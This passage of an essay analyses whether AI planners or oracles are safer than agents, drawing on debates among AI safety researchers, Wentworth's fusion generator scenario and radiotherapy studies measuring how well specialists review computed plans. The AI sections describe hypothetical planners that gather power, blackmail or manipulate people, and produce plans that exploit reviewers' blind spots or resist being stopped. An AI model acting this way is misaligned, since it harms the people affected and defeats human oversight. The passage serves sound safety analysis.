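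Neither objection works as a defence of Karnofsky's own proposal, because he had told Tallinn that he was not describing a narrow system, and his planner was supposed to cure diseases and design weapons. The objections do work as a defence of most planning software in use in 2012, and they point to narrow scope as a safeguard, which neither Karnofsky nor Yudkowsky had stressed. But having no hidden aims does little to prevent edge instantiation, since Dantzig's program had none and its objective still led to 200 bouillon cubes.

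### How the predictions have fared

Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, wrote that he had once assumed AI experts had good reasons for not worrying, and had thought the tool–agent distinction was a strong candidate for one. After talking to more of them, he concluded that no field had the relevant expertise. This is a reason to stop deferring to the experts' lack of worry, but it is little evidence about whether planners are safer than agents.

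His technical reasons are more relevant. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a longer account that he posted as a personal document, he wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behavior, might make effective agents much easier to build than effective tools. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks, also seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a system reaches its answers. He had expected such transparency to be generally achievable, and his program's honest display depended on it. He still saw some potential in tools.

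Karnofsky's expectation that people would leave the last line as `report` has held up poorly. Cars now drive routes that their own software has chosen, and coding assistants that used to suggest changes now make them. Yudkowsky had objected in 2012 that most software already acted without asking. Karnofsky was closer to right about the order of events, since AI systems became widely useful as advisers long before any could improve itself without human help.

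Yudkowsky's Rubik's Cube argument has held up well for difficult problems. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, looks for better solutions by writing and testing new programs. But neither man foresaw systems like today's chat assistants. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, had joined the 2011 phone call and suspected that the Institute's concepts "just won't apply at all to what actually happens". He was at least partly right. A language model writes its answer a piece at a time without having to list possible actions and score their outcomes, so Karnofsky's middle four lines may have no counterpart in it. The commenter who defended narrow tools had written that a black box turning English requests into plans would not deserve trust, and had doubted that anyone was discussing such a thing, but millions of people now use one.

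Yudkowsky's pessimism looks most dated on the explanation step. When GPT-3 was still the usual example of a language model, an alignment researcher argued in an online discussion that everyone was now building oracles that don't modify themselves and can explain the consequences of their plans. In the storage example, even GPT-3 seemed to understand people well enough to mention the lost music and leave out the system's own temporary files. Weak, fairly safe systems had largely overcome what Yudkowsky had presented as a serious obstacle.

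A defender of Yudkowsky's view conceded that AI systems would learn a good concept of what people want. He had read the music example as a point about how hard it is to specify a goal exactly, and a system can know what people value without having been trained to pursue it. He also didn't expect the explanations of the time to carry over to much more capable systems. A third participant thought the size of the task mattered. A program can easily explain why it will put a red block on a blue cylinder. If it recommends a tax policy, there are thousands of costs and benefits, and someone or something has to decide which to mention.

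The assistants' explanations make review easier, because a user can ask about the school or the music and usually get a sensible answer. But when the planner chooses which effects to mention, the reviewer relies on its judgment both for the plan and for checking the plan.

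## A list of plans to cure cancer: whether the danger is in the plan

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky argued in 2012 about a program and the person reading its output. About ten years later, some AI safety researchers restated Yudkowsky's worry without the program. They imagined a list of every plan that might cure cancer, sorted by how likely each is to work. They thought most of the promising plans would do great harm if anyone followed them, so an oracle that honestly recommended plans from the list would be dangerous too.

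### From a long list to a hostile plan

The list appears in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, where Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, gives a partly fictionalized account of a conversation with the AI safety researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth first notes that any sequence of steps counts as a plan, however senseless, so there are far more plans than anyone could write down, and nearly all of them would fail.

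Wentworth then asks what the plans that would work have in common. Curing cancer is hard, so a successful plan will usually include some process that predicts results, chooses steps for the results they would bring and adjusts when something goes wrong. He calls this consequentialism, in a sense unrelated to the moral theory. A successful plan will usually also gather money, laboratories, computing power or influence, because these help with almost any difficult project.

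Wentworth argues that most ways of gathering them are hostile to human values, because human values are complicated. "Get the money" is a short instruction, but adding "without theft, threats, fraud or anything else people would object to" makes it very long once someone spells out the last part. If each thing people care about ruled out half of the remaining plans, ten such things would leave about one plan in a thousand, and twenty about one in a million. These numbers are only an illustration, and Wentworth gives none.

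So far nobody has chosen a plan or acted on one. Wentworth stresses this because he thinks the problem comes from the difficulty of the search, and that people wrongly attribute it to the AI that makes decisions. If an oracle picks from the list, its answer will probably involve gaining power at other people's expense, even if the oracle is honest and easy to interpret. Arnold doubts that a careful researcher could solve this by reading the plans and discarding the hostile ones. The researcher may not be able to tell which plans are hostile, and may have to read a great many before reaching a good one.

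The argument confuses how many plans are hostile with which plans rank highest. Edge instantiation concerns the top of the list, and a friendly plan could come first even if only one plan in a million were friendly. A comment on Arnold's dialogue gives a reason to expect harmful plans at the top too. Someone asks an oracle for the plan most likely to beat a chess grandmaster. Good opening moves might still fail, since the user could blunder or have a heart attack, so the oracle tells the user to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realizes that the user knows about his affair and loses as gracefully as he can. Blackmail ranks first because it makes success slightly more certain, as the extra machines did in the story of the cauldron.

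### Plans that exist only on paper

Wentworth was trying to explain a point that Yudkowsky had struggled to get across to Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher. In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky debated in online chats how hard it is to make AI safe. Ngo suggested that "solving intellectual problems" might be less dangerous than "achieving outcomes in the world". Yudkowsky answered, "Every AI output effectuates outcomes in the world."

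Taken literally, the remark is true but proves little. A weather forecast also has effects, such as changing how many people go to the beach, and that doesn't make it dangerous. Yudkowsky later raised a more useful question when Ngo proposed a system that only writes down plans for people to look at. He asked what criterion the system uses to select the plans. A forecaster picks the forecast most likely to be true, whatever people do with it, while a planner picks plans by their predicted results, as Karnofsky's program did.

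He gave the example of a superintelligence that designs machines built from individual molecules. He saw no obvious difference in safety between a system that sends DNA sequences straight to a laboratory and one whose operators read the sequences and retype them into an email. As with the cancer protein in his 2012 reply, the operators can't judge what they are passing on. A driver, by contrast, can look at a map and see the school. The example supports a narrower conclusion, that passing a plan through people is no safeguard when they can't judge it.

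Ngo next described a planner that solves only hypothetical problems. Given a situation and a goal, it returns a plan that would work in that situation, but it does not aim to have anyone use the plan. Yudkowsky granted that this might be somewhat safer. But he pointed out that if someone entered the real situation as the hypothetical one, the planner would be as dangerous as the system Ngo was trying to avoid.

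Nate Soares, who ran Yudkowsky's institute and moderated the chats, made the point with a business plan. If a plan for a start-up makes its owner rich nearly every time, whatever the competitors do, it must contain general instructions for noticing and getting around obstacles, perhaps including how to find and exploit a rival's psychological weak points. Soares argued that such a plan is frightening whoever or whatever wrote it. He compared it to a laser that has to refocus in fog and still hit a distant target. A plan that corrects for every disturbance will also tend to correct for people who try to stop it, unless someone has managed to build in an exception. A plan from GPT-3 would have been harmless only because it would not have worked, since its steps would have been impossible or would have undone one another.

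Soares gave a further reason in a comment on Arnold's dialogue. Nobody can write out a long plan in full, because each experiment can end in many ways and the plan would need a branch for every one. He thought an oracle facing a hard request could therefore do only one of four things: find no plan, run out of time or memory, recommend running an AI that makes decisions along the way, or ask for fresh observations and return one step at a time. In the third case the reviewer is approving an agent, and in the fourth a step whose purpose is hidden.

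Some readers hoped that a short text could still hold a great deal, such as a chess book good enough for a beginner to beat the world's best player, Magnus Carlsen. One of them searched game records for an opening where Black's replies are unusually predictable. At each of six moves, Black had played the expected reply in 55 to 100 percent of games. The chance of getting all six expected replies was only about 20 percent, and a game lasts around 30 moves. Soares accepted that some plans compress well, and that people might cure cancer through a huge amount of fast trial and error, without any such reasoning system. The second concession is awkward for the argument because its main example is a cure for cancer.

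### What counts as a plan

Another commenter objected that "most plans" has no clear meaning until someone specifies what the planner may return. If it may return only a chemical mixture for doctors to inject, the mixture could in principle contain tiny robots that seize power and then research cancer. But that would take an enormous number of coordinated parts, so such mixtures would be rare even among the ones that work. The typical bad answer would be a mixture that kills both the cancer and the patient. If the planner instead returns a program to run on a server, the program has to gain some influence over laboratories and hospitals before it can affect a patient, and gaining more would be a small further step.

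The same request produces very different lists in the two cases, so the planner's designer can make the list safer by narrowing what the planner may return. The commenter expected this to help with some jobs, but thought companies would keep moving toward general systems because those are worth far more.

In a comment on Arnold's dialogue, Ngo instead tested the argument by proposing to replace "cure cancer" throughout with other tasks: winning a chess game against a grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous problem about prime numbers), founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument reads the same with each of them. It clearly fails for chess, because computers already beat grandmasters without gathering power. Ngo thought it very likely failed for the poem too, and guessed that it failed for the Riemann hypothesis.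 He was willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy. Because the argument's conclusion is the same for every task, it can't show why curing cancer should be more like taking over the galaxy than like winning at chess.

One reply was that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how closely it involves the outside world. Chess is easy and self-contained, the Riemann hypothesis is hard but self-contained, and founding a large company is hard and constantly involves the outside world. Ngo found this sensible but asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at tasks half as hard or ten times as hard. Other readers answered that chess programs are safe because their designers can describe the whole board to them, and that a general planner that knows about the outside world would bring back the problem in the Madrid example. Ngo replied that a very capable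 agent would do undesirable things if given almost any task, so its behavior at chess is little evidence of how the first system able to do a particular job would behave.

Yudkowsky's view of mathematics was close to Ngo's. He told Ngo in 2021 that a system might prove a hard theorem by combining a vast number of shallow patterns with a deep search, and that this would plausibly be much easier to do without building an agent. He expected science to be more dangerous because people have to understand and judge the answers, and the system must form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments to tell them apart. Both men expected mathematics to be one of the safer substitutions, but the company and the cancer cure remain in dispute.

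### Strong at science, weak at gaining power

For those harder cases, Ngo hoped that a planner could be much better at science than at gaining power. He argued that evolution had done very little to make human brains good at science and a great deal to make them good at competing with other people, so it should be easier to build an AI as good as Einstein at science than one equally good at taking over the world. A system trained only on questions and experimental data might never acquire some of the skills needed to gain power. For instance, it might analyze results very well for a few hours but lose track of its task if left running for a month.

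Yudkowsky answered that a system trained to drive red cars well would also be able to drive blue ones, because the two skills are nearly the same. He thought science and gaining power overlap in a similar way, since both require searching for actions that lead to a chosen result. Evolution likewise rewarded people for chipping flint axes and outwitting one another, and the same brains were later able to do nuclear physics.

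They then compared their likely biases. Yudkowsky said that people who don't know how an ability works tend to imagine it as more separable from other abilities than it is. Ngo said that ignorance also makes people lump abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears might assume that any creature that can see can also hear. Neither could measure which error was larger.

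Yudkowsky and Ngo have both since proved partly wrong. In November 2021, Yudkowsky doubted that large language models would design interesting new things by reasoning in printed text. Such models, with further training, have now found new results in mathematics and cryptography. Ngo's example of a useful weakness has not lasted, because developers have worked hard to remove it, and AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

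Ngo also wondered whether training could produce a planner that spends 99 percent of its effort on the problem and only 1 percent on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that 1 percent is plenty for a system capable of designing molecular machines, because it needs to finish the harmful thought only once. His answer assumes that level of capability. But the share of its search that a weaker planner devotes to manipulation would affect how often its plans are bad.

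### Aiming at properties of the plan

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, tried to summarize the debate for a newsletter. One proposal he drew from Ngo's side was that a planner could make effective plans while aiming at "properties of the plans" rather than at outcomes in the real world. His examples were corrigibility (leaving people able to correct or stop a system) and deference to the user. Ngo asked him to reword this to say that the planner aims at properties that "aren't just about outcomes".

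This small change is necessary because a map that scored routes only on whether they keep to roads with sidewalks might never get anyone to the airport. It must score the arrival time as well. Suppose it looks for the fastest route among those with sidewalks. If the lane past the school has a sidewalk, the map would choose it again. A property helps to the extent that it rules out bad plans, including the ones nobody has thought of. Corrigibility is attractive because it would let people stop a plan halfway, whatever its fault.

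In Shah's summary, Yudkowsky answered that such planners are possible, but that limits of this kind tend to weaken the reasoning about outcomes that makes plans work, so the first very capable systems would probably not have these limits. He had told Ngo more bluntly that asking for a planner that ignores outcomes was like asking for water that isn't wet. Also, if the property is that people approve of the plan, their approval is itself an outcome, and the system is again searching for whatever produces it.

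Shah was not persuaded that effectiveness rules out deference. He asked whether Yudkowsky, with greater intelligence, could write a plan that helped an alien civilization and left the aliens able to correct it. Yudkowsky answered that he could if someone paid him enough, but that he wouldn't want to, because he disagreed with the aliens about what the universe should be like. Shah concluded that the danger requires a badly motivated planner. Soares largely agreed, saying that "aiming the powerful optimizer is the hard bit" and that the problem would be mostly solved if someone already had a powerful system that only produced correctable plans for a given goal.

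This exchange cleared up a misunderstanding about the claim, which Shah and Yudkowsky had both been using, that the plan itself is dangerous. Shah wrote the next day that he had taken it to mean that any plan for building molecular machines is dangerous whoever made it, which he thought obviously false if the planner means well. He now took it to mean that having people read the plan adds no safety, because a badly aimed superintelligence would choose a plan that convinced its readers and still served its own goals. On this interpretation, the danger depends on how often the planner proposes bad plans and how often a reader approves one.

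### Review as a filter

In Arnold's dialogue, Wentworth says that many people imagine asking an oracle for 100 plans and finding that perhaps half of them are reasonable. He thinks the true share is far smaller. As in the calculation for Karnofsky's planner, review protects people less when good plans are scarce. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer passes 90 percent of acceptable plans and 5 percent of unacceptable ones. If 50 of the 100 plans are acceptable, the reviewer passes on average 45 of those and 2.5 of the others, so about 95 percent of the plans that pass are acceptable. If only one is acceptable, the reviewer passes on average 0.9 acceptable plans and almost 5 unacceptable ones, so only about 15 percent of the plans that pass are acceptable.

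| Acceptable plans at the start | Bad plans the reviewer passes | Passed plans that are acceptable | Plans read for each one passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5% | 95% | 2 |
| 1 in 10 | 5% | 67% | 7 |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 15% | 17 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.05% | 95% | 105 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5% | 0.002% | 20 |

To get back to 95 percent when one plan in 100 is acceptable, the reviewer may pass only about one bad plan in 2,000, and so must make this mistake a hundred times less often. The reviewer must also read about 105 plans for each one that passes. The table therefore includes both of Arnold's doubts, as errors and as reading time.

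Several reviewers could reach the stricter standard together. If three people each pass 5 percent of bad plans, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one bad plan in 8,000 gets past all three. They would also reject about a quarter of the good plans. But reviewers with the same training tend to overlook the same things, and if all three miss the same bad plans, the second and third catch nothing that the first missed. The main disagreement in a long argument beneath the dialogue was whether errors would be independent. One side proposed double-checking and combining sources of information, and the other replied that for complicated plans they would not be.

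The same argument began with a reader who doubted that the rarity of good plans is a serious obstacle. Finding a one-in-100 plan takes as much information as about 7 yes-or-no answers, and finding a one-in-10-billion plan takes only about 33. Developers could train a neural network to imitate a reviewer's judgments, then train the planner to produce what that network approves. Researchers had used a similar method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. People compared pairs of attempts and said which looked more like a backflip, so the robot could improve before it had ever succeeded.

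An opponent answered that plans take much longer to judge than backflips. If reading a plan takes 10 hours and one plan in 100 million is good, a reviewer would need more than 100,000 years, on average, to find a good one. Ranking the bad plans would speed this up, as with the backflip, but the opponent thought there might be a systematic reason why good plans are rare. A planner may keep proposing hostile plans because they work better, and training it to avoid them might make it much less capable. Similarly, a Go program that loses 99.999 percent of its games against an expert program is not a few adjustments away from winning half of them.

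A further problem with training on approval is that approval becomes the objective. If developers reward plans for seeming likely to work, they should expect effective plans with little regard to harm. If they also reward plans for looking acceptable, some of the highest-scoring plans may look acceptable because they exploit the reviewer's blind spots. Arnold was unsure whether training an oracle to return only reasonable-seeming plans would make matters better or worse. In the table's terms, such training would raise the share of acceptable plans at the start but might also raise the share of bad plans that the reviewer passes.

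Much of the dispute is about that starting share. Wentworth puts it close to zero because he pictures a search through all possible plans. It is close to 100 percent for a program that can return only legal chess moves, since a bad move loses a game and does no other harm. Reasons to think a particular planner would start well above Wentworth's figure include the drug mixture, the substitution test, Ngo's hope for a planner that is weak at gaining power, and Shah's hope that developers will aim the planner at reasonably good goals. None of these people estimated the share for an actual system, though anyone can now ask a language model for a hundred plans and read them.

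The rest of the dispute is about whether the people reviewing a plan can see its danger. Shah argued that a plan carried out by people can cause extinction only if it is too complicated for them to see where it leads. He thought there was a fair chance that this would be enough protection until AI had helped to end the danger. Yudkowsky's example was a plan to lay down trillions of atoms by following megabytes of instructions that nobody could check. Both may be right about the plans they had in mind, but many plans are more complicated than a chess move and less complicated than a molecular factory. Computed radiotherapy plans are in that range, and researchers have measured how well specialists review them.

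### A question nobody asked

The arithmetic applies only if an unacceptable plan has some fault the reviewer might notice. Wentworth described a harder case in 2020, in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*. A user asks GPT-N, an imagined future language model, to design a cheap, simple fusion generator that fits in a garage. The design works exactly as advertised. The user posts the plans online, and soon much of the world has cheap, clean power. But the user never thought to ask whether someone could easily turn the generator into a bomb. GPT-N would have answered yes. Eventually other people work out how, and anyone can then build a thermonuclear weapon at home.

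In this story the answer meets the request, and the model has no hidden aim and conceals nothing. The problem is that nobody asked whether the design could be turned into a bomb. The story is not clearly a case of edge instantiation, since nothing in it shows that the search favored designs that make good bombs. But the search might have favored them indirectly. The user asked for something cheap and simple, and parts that prevent misuse add cost and complexity, so a search for the cheapest and simplest design would tend to leave them out. This is the pattern Russell described, with safety as the variable missing from the objective.

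A more detailed request would help only with dangers that somebody had listed. In another discussion, *what are the known difficulties with this alignment approach*, a participant pointed out that a goal for a fusion reactor might mention radiation but omit toxic chemicals, waste heat and magnets that disrupt nearby electronics. The reply was to give the AI smaller jobs, such as assembling the auxiliary power system from a given set of parts, and have people check each one. Those checks would probably catch a toxic coolant, but they might not reveal the bomb, which is a danger of the finished design and not of any one part.

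Wentworth concluded that tool AI, like a table saw, is safe only if its user uses it safely. A table saw's dangers are obvious, but the main reason to use a very capable AI is to solve problems too complicated for people, and users are least likely to foresee the dangers of those problems. He preferred the kind of saw that stops when the blade touches skin, because its designers had to think of the danger only once, while every user of an ordinary saw has to remember it every time. If one user in a thousand forgets the vital question, about ten of every ten thousand will forget it, and in the fusion story one is enough because the plans can't be withdrawn once they are online.

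A critic in the comments replied that nothing is inherently safe, that defenders of tool AI had claimed only that a tool isn't searching for ways to defeat its users, and that this is still true of GPT-N. The critic also thought accident rates had been falling for centuries, as people learned how accidents happen and built tools to prevent them, and saw no reason for AI to end the trend. Another reader said that the story is about misuse, because a perfectly well-aimed system could also spread a dangerous technology, and that the remedy is to control access to the models and what they may do. This describes the ending fairly, though the person who released the design meant no harm and would presumably have kept it private if they had asked one more question.

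One reader suggested that the model should keep talking with the user until it is clear that the user understands and accepts the consequences. A simpler version would add a question to every request about what dangers the user has failed to ask about. That would have been enough in Wentworth's story, because GPT-N had the information about the bomb. It would not help with a danger that the model had also failed to identify.

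## Radiotherapy planning: how well specialists review a computed plan

Hospitals have used software to propose radiation treatments for more than twenty years, and specialists have to approve each plan before a patient receives it. Medical physicists, who check that radiation doses are accurate and safe, have measured how many faults this review catches. The software is far weaker than the systems Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Wentworth had in mind, but it also searches for the plan with the best score, and that plan can harm parts of the body that nobody included in the scoring.

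### From dose goals to beam settings

Radiotherapy destroys tumors with high-energy X-rays, which also damage the healthy tissue they cross. The machine aims beams from several directions so that they overlap at the tumor. In intensity-modulated radiotherapy (IMRT), it also varies the strength across each beam, in effect splitting the beam into many narrow beamlets, too many for a person to set one by one.

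In inverse planning, people specify the doses they want, and software searches for beamlet strengths that come close to delivering them. A clinician outlines the tumor and the nearby organs on a CT scan. The planner widens the tumor's outline by a few millimeters to form the target, in case the patient moves or lies slightly differently. The clinician sets a dose for the target and limits for the organs, in gray (Gy), the unit of absorbed radiation.

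The software scores each candidate plan by how far it departs from these goals. *Integral Dose-Based Inverse Optimization May Reduce Side Effects in Radiotherapy* gives a formula for one organ's penalty. If *D* is the dose limit and *dᵢ* is the dose in the *i*th of the small cubes that make up the organ, then

penalty = Σ ((*dᵢ* − *D*) / *D*)² × (the cube's share of the organ's volume),

where the sum covers only the cubes above the limit. Suppose the limit is 50 Gy and four equal parts of the organ receive 40, 50, 60 and 75 Gy. The parts at 40 and 50 add nothing. The part at 60 adds 0.2² × ¼ = 0.01, and the part at 75 adds 0.5² × ¼ = 0.0625, so the penalty is 0.0725.

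The program multiplies each organ's penalty by a weight, adds the results to the penalties for the target, and looks for the plan with the lowest total. According to *Prescription Value-Based Automatic Optimization of Importance Factors in Inverse Planning*, planners most often find the weights by trial and error. They run the program, look at the result and adjust, much as Dantzig did with his diet. The weights determine how much harm to the rectum is acceptable for better coverage of the tumor, so *Personalized treatment planning with a model of radiation therapy outcomes* calls these algorithms a "de facto decision making process".

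These sums leave out tissue that nobody outlined, so a cube of muscle or fat outside every outline adds nothing to the score whether it receives 5 Gy or 70 Gy. If two beam directions would treat the tumor equally well, but one grazes the rectum and the other crosses only tissue that nobody outlined, the score is best when as much radiation as possible takes the second direction. Because the penalties are squared, the best plan need not sit at a corner, as Dantzig's diets did, but it can still go to extremes in whatever the objective omits.

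### Dose dumping

Medical physicists call this dose dumping. Reddy, Mazur and colleagues (2008), in *The Potential for Dose Dumping in Normal Tissues with IMRT*, reviewed 265 plans for 55 patients, looking for normal tissue that received more than 85 percent of the prescribed dose. In 17 pelvic cases they found spots receiving 85 to 129 percent of that dose, so some healthy tissue was due to receive more than the tumor. When only part of the rectum had been outlined, and so included in the objective, any of the rest that lay in the beams received a higher dose than the outlined part, though both are the same kind of tissue.

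They also found a much more extreme fault in head-and-neck plans. When the target's outline extended even a few millimeters past the skin into the air, tissue in the path of the beams received up to 220 percent of the prescribed dose. Air absorbs almost no radiation, so presumably the software kept strengthening those beams to bring the sliver of air up to the prescribed dose.

Running the optimizer for fewer iterations reduced the dumping. This fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which the content feed's total value peaked part-way through optimization.

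Milder cases of dose dumping have reached patients. Clinicians treating head and neck cancers do not usually outline the lining of the mouth. Khattar, Kumar and S (2022), in *Delineation of Oral Mucosa as a Pseudo-Organ-at-Risk*, outlined it on plans that their hospital had already delivered and found an average dose of about 31 Gy. High doses there cause painful sores, which can interrupt treatment. Rosenthal, Chambers and colleagues (2008), in *Beam Path Toxicities to Non-Target Structures During Intensity-Modulated Radiation Therapy*, linked such sores, along with headaches, nausea and scalp damage, to IMRT beams crossing tissue that older techniques avoided.

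One remedy is to outline the neglected tissue and give it a dose limit. Another is to draw a region that corresponds to no organ, so that the software can penalize dose there. Reddy and colleagues, who call these regions phantom structures, used them to bring the dose down to 85 percent in 12 of the 17 pelvic cases. In the other five, they did so by changing the beam angles or the limits on organs. A plan in *Half‐beam volumetric‐modulated arc therapy in adjuvant radiotherapy for gynecological cancers* uses six such regions, including a ring half a centimeter wide around the whole target.

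A ring is a better fix than Dantzig's daily caps because it covers all the tissue at a given distance from the target, including tissue nobody thought about. But planners have to keep adding rings. *Development and clinical deployment of an automated planning tool*, from 2026, describes software that hospital staff now use to plan treatment for prostate cancer patients. The software places a ring between 2 and 3 centimeters from the target and tries to keep all of it below half the prescribed dose.

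Limits on unnamed tissue can also have loopholes. The protocol of one throat cancer trial allowed no more than "1% or 1 cm³" of the tissue outside the targets to exceed 72.6 Gy. In *Planning quality and delivery efficiency of sMLC delivered IMRT treatment*, every plan passed because it stayed under 1 percent, though each exceeded 1 cubic centimeter. One plan gave more than 72.6 Gy to 43 cubic centimeters and, according to the paper, "may be clinically unacceptable" despite meeting all the criteria. The rule as worded restricted very little, since 1 percent of the tissue outside the target was roughly 85 cubic centimeters for that patient.

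### Who checks a plan

*Medical Physics Practice Guideline (MPPG) 11.a* (Xia, Sintay and colleagues, 2021), published by the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, sets a minimum standard for reviewing plans. Under it, the radiation oncologist, the physician in charge, is solely responsible for the prescription and the outline of the tumor. The planner runs the software and goes through a checklist. A medical physicist then reviews the plan before the first treatment, confirming among other things that the dose matches the prescription, that the planner used the right CT scan, and that a second calculation agrees with the planned dose to within 5 percent.

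Under the guideline, the therapists who operate the machine deliberately repeat the physicist's checks of critical items such as the prescription. For IMRT, staff also measure whether the machine delivers the dose that the software calculated. The oncologist and the physicist must both approve the plan, and treatment may not proceed if anyone revokes an approval. Most patients receive their dose over several weeks, so a physicist checks the records weekly, and the guideline recommends that different people take turns.

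The physicist mainly checks whether the plan matches what the oncologist ordered. The oncologist is ultimately responsible for whether the plan is good, so noticing dose in unnamed tissue falls mostly to the oncologist. Measuring the plan on the machine does not catch this fault, because a plan that burns the wrong tissue will pass if the machine delivers it accurately.

### How many faults the physicist catches

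In *Quality control quantification (QCQ)* (2012), Ford, Terezakis and colleagues reviewed 4,407 incidents reported by staff at two academic clinics. None had harmed a patient, but 292 were potentially severe. For these and 30 minor incidents, they worked out which of 15 common checks could have caught the fault. A physicist's review could have caught 63 percent, and no other check reached 50 percent. Seven checks together could have caught 97 percent, and further checks added nothing. Measuring IMRT plans on the machine before treatment, which takes a lot of staff time, added little.

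These percentages describe what a careful reviewer could have found. Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors*, measured how often reviewers found errors in practice. They examined the 356 potentially serious near misses that began before the physicist's review over three years at one institution. The review caught or could have caught only 180 of them. Of those 180, 125 had gone through the review, and the physicists caught 47, or 38 percent.

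Incident reports can make review look worse or better than it is. A physicist who spots a mistake may have the planner correct it without filing a report, so the reports miss some of the errors that review catches. They also miss any fault that nobody noticed.

In *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans to quantify the effectiveness*, Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018) avoided both problems by planting 17 kinds of error, chosen for being common and severe, in six mock patient charts. Eight physicists reviewed the charts as they normally would and caught 67 percent of the errors (95 percent confidence interval 58 to 75 percent).

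Physicians do no better when they review one another's plans. Many hospitals hold weekly meetings for this, and *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes* cites a blinded study by Talcott and colleagues in which such meetings caught 55 percent of simulated errors.

The illustrative reviewer in Wentworth's list approved 5 percent of bad plans, while these trained specialists missed between a third and two-thirds of the faults they could have caught. Radiotherapy probably copes with this because most plans are sound before review and several people look at each one.

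### Choosing between a person's plan and a program's

In these studies, the reviewer looked for problems in a single plan. McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment*, instead gave physicians two complete plans for each prostate cancer patient. A human specialist had made one and a machine-learning program the other, and the physicians did not know which was which. They judged whether each plan was acceptable and chose the one they preferred. The first 50 patients had already finished treatment, but the next 50 were then treated with whichever plan their physician chose.

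| | Patients already treated | Patients awaiting treatment | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program's plan acceptable | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Program's plan preferred | 83% | 61% | 72% |

The program's plans were almost as acceptable in the second group, but physicians chose them much less often. The physicians did not know which plan came from the program, so distrust of AI is an unlikely explanation unless they could guess. Ridley's *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?* quotes the team's conclusion that the main cause was a change in "the perception and preference of the treating physician". Physicians seem to apply a different standard when a real patient will receive the plan, so tests on past cases may overstate how readily people will accept a planner's advice. The study did not show that the different choices were better for the patients.

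According to UHN's *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021), an account from the hospital network where the team worked, the program finds the most similar patients among 99 the hospital had treated earlier and infers the new treatment from their peer-reviewed plans. This is closer to imitating specialists than to searching freely for the plan with the lowest penalty. Plans modeled on accepted ones should rarely put dose where no specialist would have allowed it, though they would repeat whatever the specialists habitually overlooked.

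The hospital went on to use the program for most of its prostate cancer patients. Building the program took about six months, and getting staff comfortable with it took more than two years. McIntosh and Thomas Purdie, the senior author, receive royalties from a company for related technology.

### Automated planning in 2025 and 2026

More recent comparisons mostly favor the software. In *Auto-Segmentation and Auto-Planning in Automated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (2025), three reviewers each judged an automated and a manual plan for 20 patients. They would have approved the automated plan in 58 of 60 reviews and the manual one in 55. *Clinical implementation of an automated VMAT treatment planning script* (2026), which covers three years' use for head and neck cancers, reports that automated plans lowered the maximum dose to the brainstem by an average of 5.1 Gy in ten test cases, with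 similar coverage of the target.

Approval is a loose measure, however. The reviewers of the prostate plans scored the manual plan as unacceptable on a separate five-point scale in 12 of their 60 reviews, but judged that it needed revision in only five. So in at least seven reviews, a reviewer was willing to approve a plan they had also scored as unacceptable. Specialists also disagree with one another. In *Evaluation of deep learning‐based automated radiotherapy planning for early‐stage lung cancer* (2025), two oncologists accepted every automated plan, but for eight tumors in the outer part of the lung, one preferred the automated plan to the manual one five times and the other three times.

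Automation also changes what the reviewer needs to look for. The Radiation Planning Assistant, a program from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, outlines the organs and makes the plan automatically. In *Development and validation of a checklist*, Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022) gave eight physicists ten of its plans, five with planted errors. The physicists caught 68 percent of the errors. Two weeks later they reviewed ten more plans with a 90-item checklist and caught 88 percent. Some of that gain may have come from practice. In a second trial, physicists in training caught 53 percent without a checklist and 70 percent with a shorter one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

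In a newer version for prostate cancer, people do little except enter the dose and the target's margins, so Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, tested the effect of entering wrong values. Five of their 20 plans had a dose of 66 Gy instead of 60, a uniform margin of 3 millimeters instead of 4 to 6, or both. The software's plans met every dose goal for the targets as entered, so their own scores would not have revealed the underdose. Measured against the correct prostate target, the median dose reaching 98 percent of the volume fell from 59.0 Gy to 56.2, below the required 57.

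The five physicists who reviewed the plans caught 80 percent of the wrong doses and never questioned a correct one. Two of them did not check margins. The other three caught every wrong margin but accepted only 13, 31 and 63 percent of the correct ones. If one plan in a hundred had a wrong margin, the physicist who accepted 31 percent would flag about 69 of the hundred, and colleagues would soon ignore the flags.

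In half the plans, the target's name indicated whether the margin was standard. The physicists seem not to have noticed, possibly because they didn't expect to find this information there. Adding an outline for comparison didn't help either. Margins are hard to measure in three dimensions, and different planning programs draw them slightly differently, so a correct margin can look wrong.

### What gets caught and what gets through

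Detection depends heavily on the kind of fault.

| Planted fault | Study | Reviews that caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Planned dose differs from the prescribed dose | Gopan and colleagues (2018) | 92% |
| Wrong dose typed into the automated planner | Court and colleagues | 80% |
| Wrong margin typed into the automated planner | Court and colleagues | 60%, with many false alarms |
| Beams centered on the wrong point in the planning software | Gopan and colleagues (2018) | 38% |
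| Dose scaled too high or too low in an automated plan | Nealon and colleagues | 25%, or 75% with a checklist |
| Plan based on the wrong CT scan | Gopan and colleagues (2018) | 0% |

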